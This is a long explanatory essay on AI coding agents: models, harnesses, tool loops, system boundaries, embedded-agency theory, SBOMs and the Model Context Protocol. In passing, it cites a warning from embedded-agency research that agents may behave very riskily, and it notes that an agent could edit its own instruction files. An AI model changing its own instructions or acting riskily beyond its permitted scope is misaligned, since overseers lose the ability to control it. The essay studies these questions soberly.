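# How AI Software Differs from Ordinary Software: System Boundaries, Self-Modification and the Use of Other Programs

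## Programs, processes and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a trained model picks the next action and ordinary code carries it out. According to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), coding agents, which read, edit and run other software, first appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025. They run on the same computers and operating systems as spreadsheets and web browsers, and most of what an engineer installs with one is conventional code. But people say that agents use other programs in the middle of a job, start copies of themselves or rewrite their own instructions, which few would say of a spreadsheet. Judging those descriptions requires a few terms, most of which predate AI.

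### A payroll program

A small company might have a payroll program that reads a file of the week's hours every Friday, works out what each employee has earned and writes a second file for the bank. Its source code is a few hundred lines of text in a programming language such as Python. One line sets the number of hours after which overtime begins, and another multiplies the hours beyond that by one and a half times the normal rate. A program is a set of instructions like these, stored as code in a file, which a computer carries out when somebody starts the program.

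An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, shares a computer's memory and hardware among the programs running on it. When a clerk starts the payroll program, the operating system loads the program's instructions into memory and creates a process, which is one execution of the program with its own memory and permissions. This process lasts perhaps two seconds. If two clerks start the payroll program at the same time, there are two processes but only one program. Neither process can ordinarily read the other's unfinished calculations, because the operating system keeps their memory separate.

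Permissions determine which files a process may open and what else it may do on the machine. The payroll process typically inherits them from the clerk who started it, so it can read the hours file and write to the payments folder. If it tried to open the directors' contracts and the clerk's account had no access to them, the attempt would fail.

Few programs contain all the instructions they use. To find out which days are public holidays, the payroll program loads a library, which is code that other programmers published for reuse. The library's instructions then run inside the payroll process, with the same permissions. To calculate tax, the payroll program uses a network service, which is a program, usually on another machine, that answers requests sent to it. The payroll program sends each employee's gross pay over the network to the tax office's service and gets back the amount to withhold.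 The company can keep one version of the holiday library for ten years, but it never sees the tax service's code and can't stop the tax office from replacing it overnight.

### The model and the harness

Suppose one of the payroll program's tests fails. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a case with a known answer and checks whether the result matches. This one uses a 45-hour week at $20 an hour. The program returns $900, but the right answer is $950, which is 40 hours at $20 and five at $30. An engineer starts a coding agent in the program's folder and types a request to fix the failing test.

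The central part of the agent is a model, a trained neural network that turns input text into output text through a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The architecture is the layout of the calculation. The weights are the numbers in it, often many billions, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over huge amounts of text to improve the model's predictions. Whatever the model has learned about overtime pay is somewhere in the weights, but no engineer typed it in, and nobody can look it up on a particular line as they could in the payroll program.

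A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Gunsilius and colleagues describe it, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, the same input can produce different outputs.

A model on its own therefore produces only text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that feeds it text, carries out the actions specified in its output and keeps its records. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent states that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses "harness" more narrowly, for the software that runs the agent's cycle of steps, and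 calls the additional tools and memory a "scaffold". In the broader sense, which Gunsilius and colleagues also record, the harness is every part of the agent except the model. The broader sense is easier to work with because it divides the agent into only two parts, the model and the harness.

A harness can be tiny. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a harness Valente built for teaching and research. Ark has 1,471 lines of Python and depends on two outside libraries, one for contacting the model and one for running tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote nearly all of those lines while Valente reviewed them. They are still ordinary code, because anyone who knows Python can read the 18 lines of Ark's main loop and work out what each one does. Ordinary code therefore differs from a trained model whether or not a human wrote the code.

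Commercial harnesses are much bigger, though their core seems similar. In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Code's source code and found a simple loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats. Most of the code is outside this loop and handles things like permission checks and the storage of past sessions. They cite a community estimate that only about 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic". That is a share of the harness code, which doesn't include the model. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, and the harness contacts it over the internet, much as the payroll program contacts the tax office.

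Little of an agent's competence comes from the harness alone. Valente first connected Ark to two models from the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download, and found the results generally unsatisfactory. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Ark solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks. This was not a controlled comparison, because Ark itself was changing over the same months. But Reid and colleagues also argue that agents in general need a harness and that much of their skill has to come from the model.

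### One turn of the loop

Once the engineer submits the request, the harness assembles the context, which is the text the model gets at one step. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the context in Codex starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a note on which folders the agent may write to. Next come any project instructions (such as "run the tests with pytest"), the current folder, and the engineer's message. The harness sends all of this to the model as one input.

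The model outputs a request, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, in this case the command that runs the payroll tests. A tool is a program or service that a harness can run at an agent's request. Ark offers five tools, for listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests and finishing. Codex includes a more general tool that takes any command the model writes and passes it to the operating system.

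Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The harness, which is ordinary code, picks the request out of the model's output and checks it against the user's rules. These may allow the command, forbid it or require the engineer's approval. If the request passes, the harness runs the command, and the operating system starts a new process for the test-running program. (A few tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers instead.) The new process loads the payroll code, runs it on the 45-hour week and prints an error message that 900 does not equal 950. If the rules had forbidden the command, the harness would have put a rejection message in place of the result.

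The harness's rules and the operating system's permissions both limit what an agent can do. The operating system's permissions are often broad. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent started in a folder can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, subject to the harness's rules.

Finally, the harness adds the test output to the context, which ends the turn. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* defines a turn as one pass through this loop. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool requests, so turn counts from different companies may not be comparable.

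In the second turn, the context also includes the error. The model outputs a request to read the file with the pay calculation, which starts overtime after 48 hours instead of 40. In the third turn, the model outputs an edit to that line and a request to run the tests again, and the tests pass. In the fourth, it outputs only a sentence telling the engineer what was wrong, with no request, so the harness stops. Valente's test set includes a similar bug, a miscalculated discount threshold in a small online shop. Ark fixed it with six tool requests in about 15 seconds.

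All eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines run some variation of this loop. The word "agent" now means a model and its harness working in such a loop, in which the model chooses the next action and sees the result. A script that always ran the tests, sent the error to a model and pasted the reply into the same file could use the same model, but most people in the field would call it a workflow, because a programmer fixed the order of steps beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers any compound software system that includes at least one AI model and acts in some environment. Under both definitions the model is one component of something larger, although standards bodies and lawmakers disagree over where an "AI model" stops and an "AI system" starts.

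### What stays the same between turns

A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model had the same weights in the first turn, before the file was in its context, as in the third, when it output the correct edit. The output changed because the context had changed. Changing the weights requires further training, a separate process that repairing a payroll program does not start.

Since the model retains nothing from one call to the next, the harness has to send the history again every time. Codex sends all of it, so each new input starts with an exact copy of the previous one and the provider can reuse earlier computation. Ark sends only the last four steps and a short summary of which files the agent has read. In either case, the context window limits how much the harness can send. It is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When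 a Codex session gets too close to this limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

Anything that lasts beyond the session has to be stored outside the model. Claude Code can save notes to a file as it works, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, at the start of the next session. The notes are added to the model's context, and its weights don't change.

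An instance is one running copy of a model or agent, with its own context. If two engineers each start the coding agent, there are two instances. An instance is to an agent roughly what a process is to a program, though the match is loose because an agent at work can involve several processes on several machines. The two engineers' instances may depend on identical weights on the same provider's servers while their contexts share nothing about the payroll bug. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that instances of one underlying system can also have different tools and instructions. An agent can itself start other instances, called subagents, for parts of its task.

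### Three questions

It is not always clear what belongs on a list of a system's parts. The payroll program's list would include its source code and the holiday library, though the tax service is debatable. The agent's list would include the harness and the model. It is less clear whether to include the test-running program, which was on the computer before the agent was and took part in the repair for a few seconds.

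The payroll program writes a new file every Friday, but this doesn't change the program itself. The agent changed a line in somebody else's program, using a tool that edits text files in general. An agent could use the same tool to change the files that hold its own instructions, if permissions allow.

The payroll program and the agent both use other programs as they run, but those programs are chosen differently. The payroll program contacts the tax service because a line of its code contains the address. The agent's harness ran the tests because the model had just output a request to run them, and with a different error message the next request might have been for a different program.

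## What it means for a software system to have a boundary

A boundary is a stated rule for what belongs to a system and what belongs to its surroundings. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, first describes a boundary as a "physical or logical perimeter" and adds that the perimeter can follow programmatic, operational or jurisdictional control. Even security staff, who need an exact list of a system's parts, have several ways to draw up that list.

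A system is delimitable if somebody can list its parts using a stated rule for what falls inside its boundary. The list must be finite, and two people who apply the same rule at the same moment should get the same list. The parts can change over time, and a different rule may well produce a different list. So it makes little sense to call the payroll program delimitable, or the coding agent not delimitable, without stating the rule.

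### Five rules, two programs

Under the most familiar rule, a system consists of the code that somebody shipped. The payroll program includes its few hundred lines and the holiday library, because the company installed them together. It excludes the tax service, because the company never received that code. When the engineer has typed the request but the harness has not yet called the model, the agent includes the harness and the libraries it depends on. It excludes the model, which usually stays on the provider's servers, so an inventory of everything the engineer installed would leave out the part that picks the actions.

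The boundary could instead be drawn around what is running on the machine, by listing the process that starts when a user launches the program and any processes it starts. For the payroll program, the list contains one process for two seconds on a Friday, which includes the holiday library's instructions, and is empty for the rest of the week. For the agent, the list contains the harness's process. The test-running program isn't on the list yet but will be within seconds. The model is left out because it runs in processes on the provider's machines, which the harness didn't start.

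Security officials tend to set a system's boundary by authorization. NIST's glossary defines an *information system boundary* as all the components that an official authorizes for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization. A manager at the small company might approve the payroll program, the library and the clerk's computer. The tax office authorizes its own service, so that service is outside the system. FedRAMP's *Authorization Boundary Guidance*, written for companies that sell cloud services to the US government, quotes the federal definition of an external service as one "used by, but not a part of" the system. A model on another company's servers seems to fit that description too. The agent's system would then consist of the harness, the project folder and whichever tools the manager has approved.

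Often nobody has approved anything, and the nearest substitute is the list of everything the user's account may open or run. That list is enormous and about equally long for both programs. For example, the operating system would let the payroll process open the clerk's web browser, but the process never does, because its code contains no instruction to do so.

The storage rule includes data that survive from one run to the next and that the next run depends on. For the payroll program, it includes the code, the library and the tax office's tables, but not this week's hours file, which next Friday's run won't read. For the agent, it includes the harness's files, the project instructions, any saved notes and the model's weights, which puts the model back inside the boundary. A stricter version might count only data on the company's own disks, which would exclude both the weights and the tax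 tables.

Finally, an investigator looking into a wrong payment would want to include everything without which the result would have been different. That covers the tax service, the clerk who typed in the hours, the processor and the power station. The list has no natural end, so it needs a cutoff, such as counting only software that ran during the job. With that cutoff, a programmer can predict most of the payroll program's list by reading the code, but nobody can complete the agent's list at the start of its task, because the model hasn't yet output any requests.

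| Component | Shipped code | Processes | Permissions | Storage | Causal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday library | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tax service | no | no | no | yes (its tables) | yes |
| Harness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model on provider's servers | no | no | no | yes (its weights) | yes |
| Test-running program | no | not yet | if approved | no | if the model requests it |

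The tax service and the model have the same entries in every column. This is odd, since the tax service supplies one number per employee and the model picks every action the agent takes. If the engineer downloaded an open model and let the harness start it on the same computer, the model's entries would all become "yes", but the agent would still do the same work in the same way. The five rules depend on where a part is, who controls it and whether it played a role, but not on how large that role was.

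### Karnow's argument that every program changes

All five rules also depend on the assumption that "the payroll program" names one lasting thing. Curtis Karnow, a lawyer, doubted this in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). The paper is mainly about who should pay when software agents cause damage, but its argument about programs doesn't depend on the law.

A program on a 1990s Windows computer typically needed dozens of smaller pieces besides its main file. These included settings files, drivers for devices such as disks, and dynamic link libraries (DLLs), which are files of ready-made functions that Windows loads when a program calls for them. The program's behavior at any moment depended on all of these pieces. Several programs often shared the same ones, so a change made for one program could alter another.

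Karnow's next premise is that data can act as instructions. A computer stores both in the same binary form, and a programmer can get the same result by changing either the program or the data it reads. In the payroll bug, overtime starts after 48 hours because of a number in the code, but the programmer could have put that number in a settings file instead. Changing it to 40 fixes the bug in both cases, although in the second case the program stays the same. Karnow's own example is the macro virus, a set of instructions hidden in a Microsoft Word document. The instructions run when the user opens what looks like a letter.

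Karnow concludes that the accurate unit is a "processing environment", which contains data and instructions together. Because the data change constantly, the environment changes even when a program's code does not, and Karnow thinks it equally correct to call the program itself changeable. He writes that "all programs should be thought of as polymorphic", a term also used for viruses that keep altering their form to escape detection.

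People still give programs names and treat them as the same from one year to the next, and copyright law could hardly work otherwise. Karnow calls these assumptions "convenient fictions" and compares them with the legal fiction that a corporation is a lasting entity. They work to some extent and for some purposes, but become less useful as the software's behavior departs from the continuity they assume.

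His best example is a small file called WINSOCK.DLL. In 1995 CompuServe, Netscape and Microsoft all sold internet programs for Windows, and these programs could call networking functions in a shared library of that name, which followed a public technical standard. When a user installed Microsoft's package, the installer renamed the existing file WINSOCK.OLD and replaced it with Microsoft's own WINSOCK.DLL. Other companies' programs couldn't use the new file, so they failed even though nobody had changed their code.

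The case shows convincingly that a program can depend on things its maker neither controls nor ships. It is weaker evidence that programs have no real boundaries, because it is hard even to say what went wrong without drawing some. A rival's browser was the same program before and after the installation if we define the program as the code its maker shipped, but it was different if we define it as everything that ran in its process, since another library now loaded there.

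Karnow's reasoning also has a gap. He says that we *could* just as correctly call a static program dynamic if we counted its changing data as part of it, and then that we *should* think of all programs that way. The second claim assumes a choice of boundary that the first leaves open. The fact that data and instructions are both binary does little to settle that choice. If the clerk typed "delete the payments folder" into the hours column, the payroll program would stop with an error, because its code only does arithmetic on that column. Word ran macros because its programmers had written it to run them.

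Karnow's premise fits a coding agent much better. Anything in the context, including a test's output, can change which command the agent runs next, so its working instructions are hard to separate from its data.

The comparison with corporations still supports the narrower claim that boundaries depend on purpose. A corporation exists by convention, yet a court can usually establish which bank accounts belong to it. Similarly, a technician repairing the broken browser needs to know what loads into its process, a copyright lawyer needs to know which code Netscape wrote, and both can get an exact answer.

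### Boundaries by degree

Karnow's argument relies on the fact that programs and their surroundings constantly affect each other. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) had already described how parts can interact in this way and still be separate. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside them. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so the details inside them hardly matter.

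Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. The cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 12 and 10. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves by 40% of its difference from the other cubicle in the room, and by 1% of its difference from each cubicle in the other room. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

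After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.2 degrees and both in room B are at about 11.8. The ten-degree gap between room A's cubicles has almost disappeared, while the gap between the rooms' averages has only fallen from 14 degrees to 12.4. Someone who ignored room B would have predicted 25 degrees for room A, which is less than a degree off. After four days, rooms A and B are at about 18.1 and 17.9 degrees, so the same prediction would be about seven degrees too high. But someone forecasting room A's temperature would still need to know only the average temperature of room B, not the temperature of each cubicle in it.

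Simon writes the rates of heat flow as a grid of numbers and picks a small number, epsilon, as the upper limit for any link between different parts. With epsilon at 0.05, the two rooms count as separate parts, because the links between them are only 0.01. With epsilon at 0.005, they don't, and the whole building is the smallest separate system. Simon notes that the number of systems that qualify depends on how good an approximation one insists on. He does the same with chemical bonds, where a cutoff just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules.

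This is a good reply to the argument that a system in constant interaction with others has no boundary. It also helps distinguish the tax service from the model, which had seemed oddly alike. The harness depends on the model far more closely than the payroll program depends on the tax service. If the tax service goes offline, the payroll program can still work out everyone's gross pay, but not the withholding. If the model goes offline, the harness can still assemble a context, but it has no output to act on.

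However, somebody first has to choose what to measure. A payroll run for 50 employees sends 50 requests to the tax service, whereas the agent's four-turn repair called the model four times, so the payroll program and the tax service are the closer pair if we count messages. If we measure how easily an engineer can replace a part, the harness and the model are easy to separate, since Valente could connect Ark to a different model. Simon's method makes a boundary a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question, but the person using it still has to choose the measure and the cutoff.

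The method is also hard to apply to some systems. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later writing, points out that non-linear causes are a problem for near-decomposability. In the building, a weak link always has a small effect in the short run. In software, one incompatible file can stop a program at once, as WINSOCK.DLL did, and a slightly different error message might lead an agent to run a different command. Simon made an exception for consumers in an economy, who have strong links to nearly every industry. An operating system is linked to programs in a similar way, so it would be hard to find a cutoff that separated it from all of them.

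### The standard picture of an agent

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, usually take the boundary as given. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize over time.

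*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a more compact version. It begins with an interface, which is a set A of at least two possible actions and a set O of at least one possible observation. A history is a sequence of action-observation pairs, and H is the set of all histories. The agent and the environment are then two functions:

agent: H → probabilities over A

environment: H × A → probabilities over O

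The agent takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action it might take next. The environment takes the same history plus the newest action and returns a probability for each thing the agent might observe. Under this definition, an agent is just its pattern of responses, so two programs with different code would be the same agent if they responded to every history with the same probabilities.

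The payroll repair fits this definition well, since the request to run the tests is an action and the error message is an observation. But the definition doesn't determine where the interface goes. If the interface is drawn around the model alone, the harness is part of the environment, and when the harness blocks a command, the agent observes that. If it is drawn around the model and harness together, the same block is an internal step that isn't visible from outside.

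Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is outside it. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, and its knowledge may extend well beyond that limit. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment. Taken literally, the rule would also put a coding agent's weights outside the agent, since the model can't change them in ordinary use, though presumably nobody wants to draw the boundary there. Their textbook allows the boundary to go in different places for different purposes. In one exercise, a driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel, the twist of the tires on the road, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and the student has to say whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations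 can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

Moving the boundary may change what a researcher can prove, even when the program's behavior stays the same. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows this with a small example. Two situations are equally likely, and the only possible action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Suppose an early processing step makes the situations look identical to the learner, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If that step counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5. The prediction is then exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5.

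If the blurring counts as part of the agent, there are two situations, and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each. The average squared error is 0.25, and the guarantee drops to 0.5 − 2√0.25, or −0.5, although no reward in the problem is below zero. The data and the learning procedure are the same in both versions. Jiang then develops an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees don't depend on that choice. So some statements about a system depend on where its boundary is drawn, and some of those can be restated so that they don't.

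Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize the point. They argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and they repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. They think that whether something is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame", which includes a choice of boundary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work. They also call the choice of boundary arbitrary, which seems too strong. Bohr's example suggests that the activity largely determines the boundary, and Abel and colleagues discuss choosing a frame by its usefulness.

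### Agents inside their environments

The two-function picture allows only actions and observations to cross the line between agent and environment, wherever that line is drawn. This is a deeper problem than where to draw it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in practice as a language model with access to tools, and counts computers as part of the environment. The environment then carries out the agent's own calculations, and neither of the two functions accounts for that.

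Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, objected to the standard picture for this reason and compared it to dualism, the view that mind and body are separate substances. In the standard picture, nothing in the environment can damage the agent, and the agent's computing resources are unrelated to the environment's. They warned that an agent may tend toward very risky behavior if it doesn't recognize that something outside it might alter its memory or computer.

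They removed the separation in two stages. First they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment determines what the next version actually is, which may be different. Separate actions and observations then become unnecessary, because the environment can write any information straight into the agent's memory. At this stage a separate machine with unlimited power still runs the agent's code. In the second stage the environment runs it too, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's value becomes:

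V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) × [γ u(h, π) + V(h, π)]

Here h is the sequence of states that the agent's code and memory have been in, and π is a possible next state. The environment produces that state with probability ρ. The function u scores the result, γ is the weight given to that time step, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation has no term for an action or an observation and no separate function for the agent, which appears only as a part of the environment that somebody has chosen to score.

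Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its score depends on how long a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The designer decides which cells are the agent at the start, but once the grid runs, the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear", and the heart may drift away from the original square. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework might be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and makes an agent's behavior harder to reason about.

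*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a related case with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about his own brain, which isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else.

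The best theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealized design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI isn't among the things it can consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment isn't among those the first one considers, and mathematical guarantees that require it to be there no longer apply.

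Where Emmy draws the boundary can affect what she should do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two copies of her with the same code and the same experiences. She controls one robot if she draws the boundary around one copy, but two if she draws it around the decision procedure that both copies run, and then a different choice may be best. Treating oneself as part of the world also brings new difficulties. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a follow-up to Orseau and Ring by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein and Soares found that, in one model based on formal logic, an agent that uses a simple approach to reasoning about its own future versions can put off an important task forever.

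An embedded system can still have a boundary. Somebody could list the cells in the starting square, or the files on a disk. These authors reject the assumption that the boundary stays in place by itself while the system runs. That assumption was never true of ordinary software either. The payroll program's code is a file on a disk, and other programs can overwrite it, as the coding agent did when it repaired the overtime rule. People can usually ignore this because the payroll program doesn't choose its actions by predicting their effects, so no prediction can go wrong by leaving the program itself out. A theory of agents that do make such predictions has to account for possible changes to the agent itself.

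### Finding the agent in the code

In a simple learning program, it may not be clear which lines of code are the agent. Brian Tomasik (2014) notes in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that the boundary between agent and environment is often unclear, especially when the program is one long series of commands without separate modules.

A ten-line program can learn to walk to the end of a corridor with five squares. One line picks a step, left or right, from a table of expected rewards. The next adds the step to the current position, another sets the reward to 1 if the position is 5, and another updates the table. According to the textbook, the choice of step and the table belong to the agent, and the position and reward belong to the environment. But nothing in the code marks this division. All ten lines run in one process with the same permissions, and a programmer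 could merge the choice and the movement into a single line without changing what the program does.

Tomasik thinks people handle such cases by drawing conceptual boundaries around parts that are "relatively connected and stable". This is close to Simon's idea and has the same limits. In the corridor program, every line affects the others at every step, so there are no weakly connected parts to separate, and readers have to divide it using their knowledge of what each line is for. A coding agent is easier to divide, because its harness and its model usually run on different machines and exchange only text.

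## Calling programs chosen during the run

The payroll program has depended on other people's code from the start, and somebody had to choose its holiday library and tax service. In ordinary software, this choice can come months before the program runs or a fraction of a second before the call, and the developer doesn't always make it.

### How ordinary programs find other code

The earliest time to choose a library is when the developer builds the program. In static linking, a tool called a linker copies the library's instructions into the program's file. The developer picks the library and the exact version, and every customer gets the same copy. If the library's maintainers later fix a mistake, customers keep the mistake until the developer builds and ships a new file.

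Dynamic linking leaves the library in a separate file. The program's file stores only the library's name and the names of the functions it uses. When the program starts, the operating system searches a list of folders for a file with that name and loads it into the process. Whoever manages the computer therefore determines which code the program gets under the name the developer chose. WINSOCK.DLL was linked this way, so one company's installer could break another company's browser by replacing the file.

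With plug-ins, the developer doesn't even choose the name of the program to be called. Suppose the payroll program looks in a folder every time it starts and loads any file there that contains a function called `make_payslip`. The developer wrote that rule but can't list the plug-ins in advance, since most of them don't exist yet. A customer can add a Welsh-language payslip ten years later by putting a file in the folder. Browser extensions work in a similar way.

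With a web service such as the tax office's, the developer or whoever edits the settings file chooses only the address. The tax office chooses the program that handles requests there and could replace it halfway through a payroll run.

A program can also look up the address in a directory just before the call. Large websites do this constantly. They start and stop copies of a service as demand changes, each copy registers its address, and a program that needs the service requests the address of a running copy. In 2000 IBM, Microsoft and Ariba launched UDDI, a directory in which one company's software could look up web services offered by companies it had never dealt with. With a directory like that, the payroll program could request a tax service for Oregon and get an address that its developer had never seen. Few companies used UDDI that way, and the public version closed in 2006.

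The directory lookup is a narrow case of recruitment, which means bringing an existing program into a task already under way. Ordinary software could therefore recruit programs long before there were language models. But the developer still decides in advance what the other program is for. The lookup may return different tax services but never a spell-checker, because the payroll program is written to take one number and subtract it from the gross pay.

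### Software bills of materials

Because developers choose so many of a program's components before they ship it, they can list them. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, usually with each component's name, version and supplier, and the other components it depends on. The payroll program's SBOM would include the holiday library and any library that the holiday library uses, even if the payroll developer never noticed it.

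Such a list is most useful when somebody finds a security flaw. In December 2021, a serious flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events, became public, and many companies struggled to work out which of their products contained the library. A company with an up-to-date SBOM for every product could have searched the SBOMs for "Log4j".

An SBOM gives less information about a component the later that component is chosen. It lists the exact version of a statically linked library that will run, but for a dynamically linked library it lists the version the developer expected, and a particular machine may load another. A customer who adds plug-ins needs a new SBOM. For the tax service, an SBOM could list at most the service's address, because the company never receives the code.

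A coding agent's harness is ordinary code, so it can have an SBOM as well. Ark's would be short, with only two outside libraries at the top level. Codex's would cover the harness and everything shipped with it, but one of Codex's tools takes any command the model writes, and an SBOM can't list those commands in advance.

### A tool call in detail

Before an agent's model can request a tool, its context must contain a text description of the tool. This usually includes a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool takes (the details it needs for a particular call). An early specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. Its schema requires one argument, `location`, which must be text and is described as a city name or zip code.

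Suppose the payroll engineer asks the coding agent why somebody got double pay on a Monday in May. The context contains descriptions of three tools, one for reading files, one for running the tests and one that returns a country's public holidays for a given year. The model outputs a request for the holiday tool, with the country and year as arguments. It chooses the tool through the same token-by-token calculation that produces the rest of its output, and the choice depends on the tool's description. No code in the harness links questions about Mondays to the holiday tool. If the description were wrong, the model could easily request the wrong program, because the code behind the tool isn't in the context.

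From this point, ordinary software handles the call, as it did when the harness ran the payroll tests. In the weather example, the request contains the location "New York", and the result added to the context is a short text that gives 72°F and partly cloudy conditions, with a marker showing that no error occurred.

The two programs use results differently. The payroll program puts the tax service's number into one calculation and goes on to the next employee, whatever the number is. In the agent, the returned text helps determine which program is called next, and that program may do a completely different job. If the holiday tool returns a list that includes that Monday, the model may simply answer the engineer. If the Monday is missing, the model may request the file with the pay rules, and then perhaps the tests.

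### The Model Context Protocol

Ten harnesses and twenty services would need 200 connectors if every harness had its own way of describing tools. With one shared format, they need 30, one for each harness and one for each service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such a format, in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools in the standard format, either on the user's computer or over the internet. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request to get the descriptions and a `tools/call` request to run a tool.

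Many of these servers provide access to older software. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers, of which 89% relied fully or partly on an existing web service. Most of their tools only passed requests along, and the servers typically offered only about a fifth of the service's operations. The payroll company's tax service could become an MCP tool in the same way, without any change to the service.

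The supply of tools has grown very fast. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 368,754 valid listings from 17 online marketplaces. Removing duplicates left 124,267 separate projects. They found 1,328,233 tools in the source code of the 110,482 projects in the seven most common programming languages.

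Those are projects with public source code, and some of them may never have had a user. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for running servers instead. It reports more than 21,000 instances detectable on the public internet, 640 of which it confirmed as working production servers in July 2026. Neither count measures how many servers people use, because an internet scan can't find a server that runs only on somebody's laptop. Between two consecutive measurements, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

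A harness often puts the description of every available tool into the context, which can't work for a million tools. If each description took 100 tokens, 1.3 million tools would take 130 million tokens, and Anthropic's tests of its own models in September 2026 used context windows of at most one million tokens. A person can choose a few servers beforehand, as people who browse the marketplaces do, or the agent can search during the run. To search, the model uses a tool provided by the harness and outputs a phrase such as "public holidays by country". The harness then adds the closest matches to the context, and the model picks from those. UDDI also let software search for services, but a developer had to decide beforehand what kind of service the program would look for.

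Many tools do the same thing, which complicates the search. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail, with names like `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. Some of the projects behind them had changed within the previous few weeks, while others hadn't for more than a year. Tang and colleagues sorted most of the tools they had collected into 58,915 narrow categories by what each tool does. About 98.5% of the sorted tools shared a category with at least one other, though nearly a quarter of the categories contained a single tool. The sorting was imperfect, since only 85% of the pairs they sampled from the same category did comparable jobs. Even so, grouping the candidate tools by category instead of putting them in one flat list helped all four models they tested complete more tasks. The gain reached 12 percentage points when the list was crowded.

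### Fixed, growing and open-ended lists

An agent's tool list can be fixed before the task starts, for example to a calculator, the holiday lookup and a text search. Each tool runs one known program, so an SBOM could cover all of them, as it could for the payroll program. A fixed list limits which programs the agent can run, but it has little bearing on how closely anyone supervises the agent. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but does large numbers of sums in the background without supervision. They call this low agency with high autonomy.

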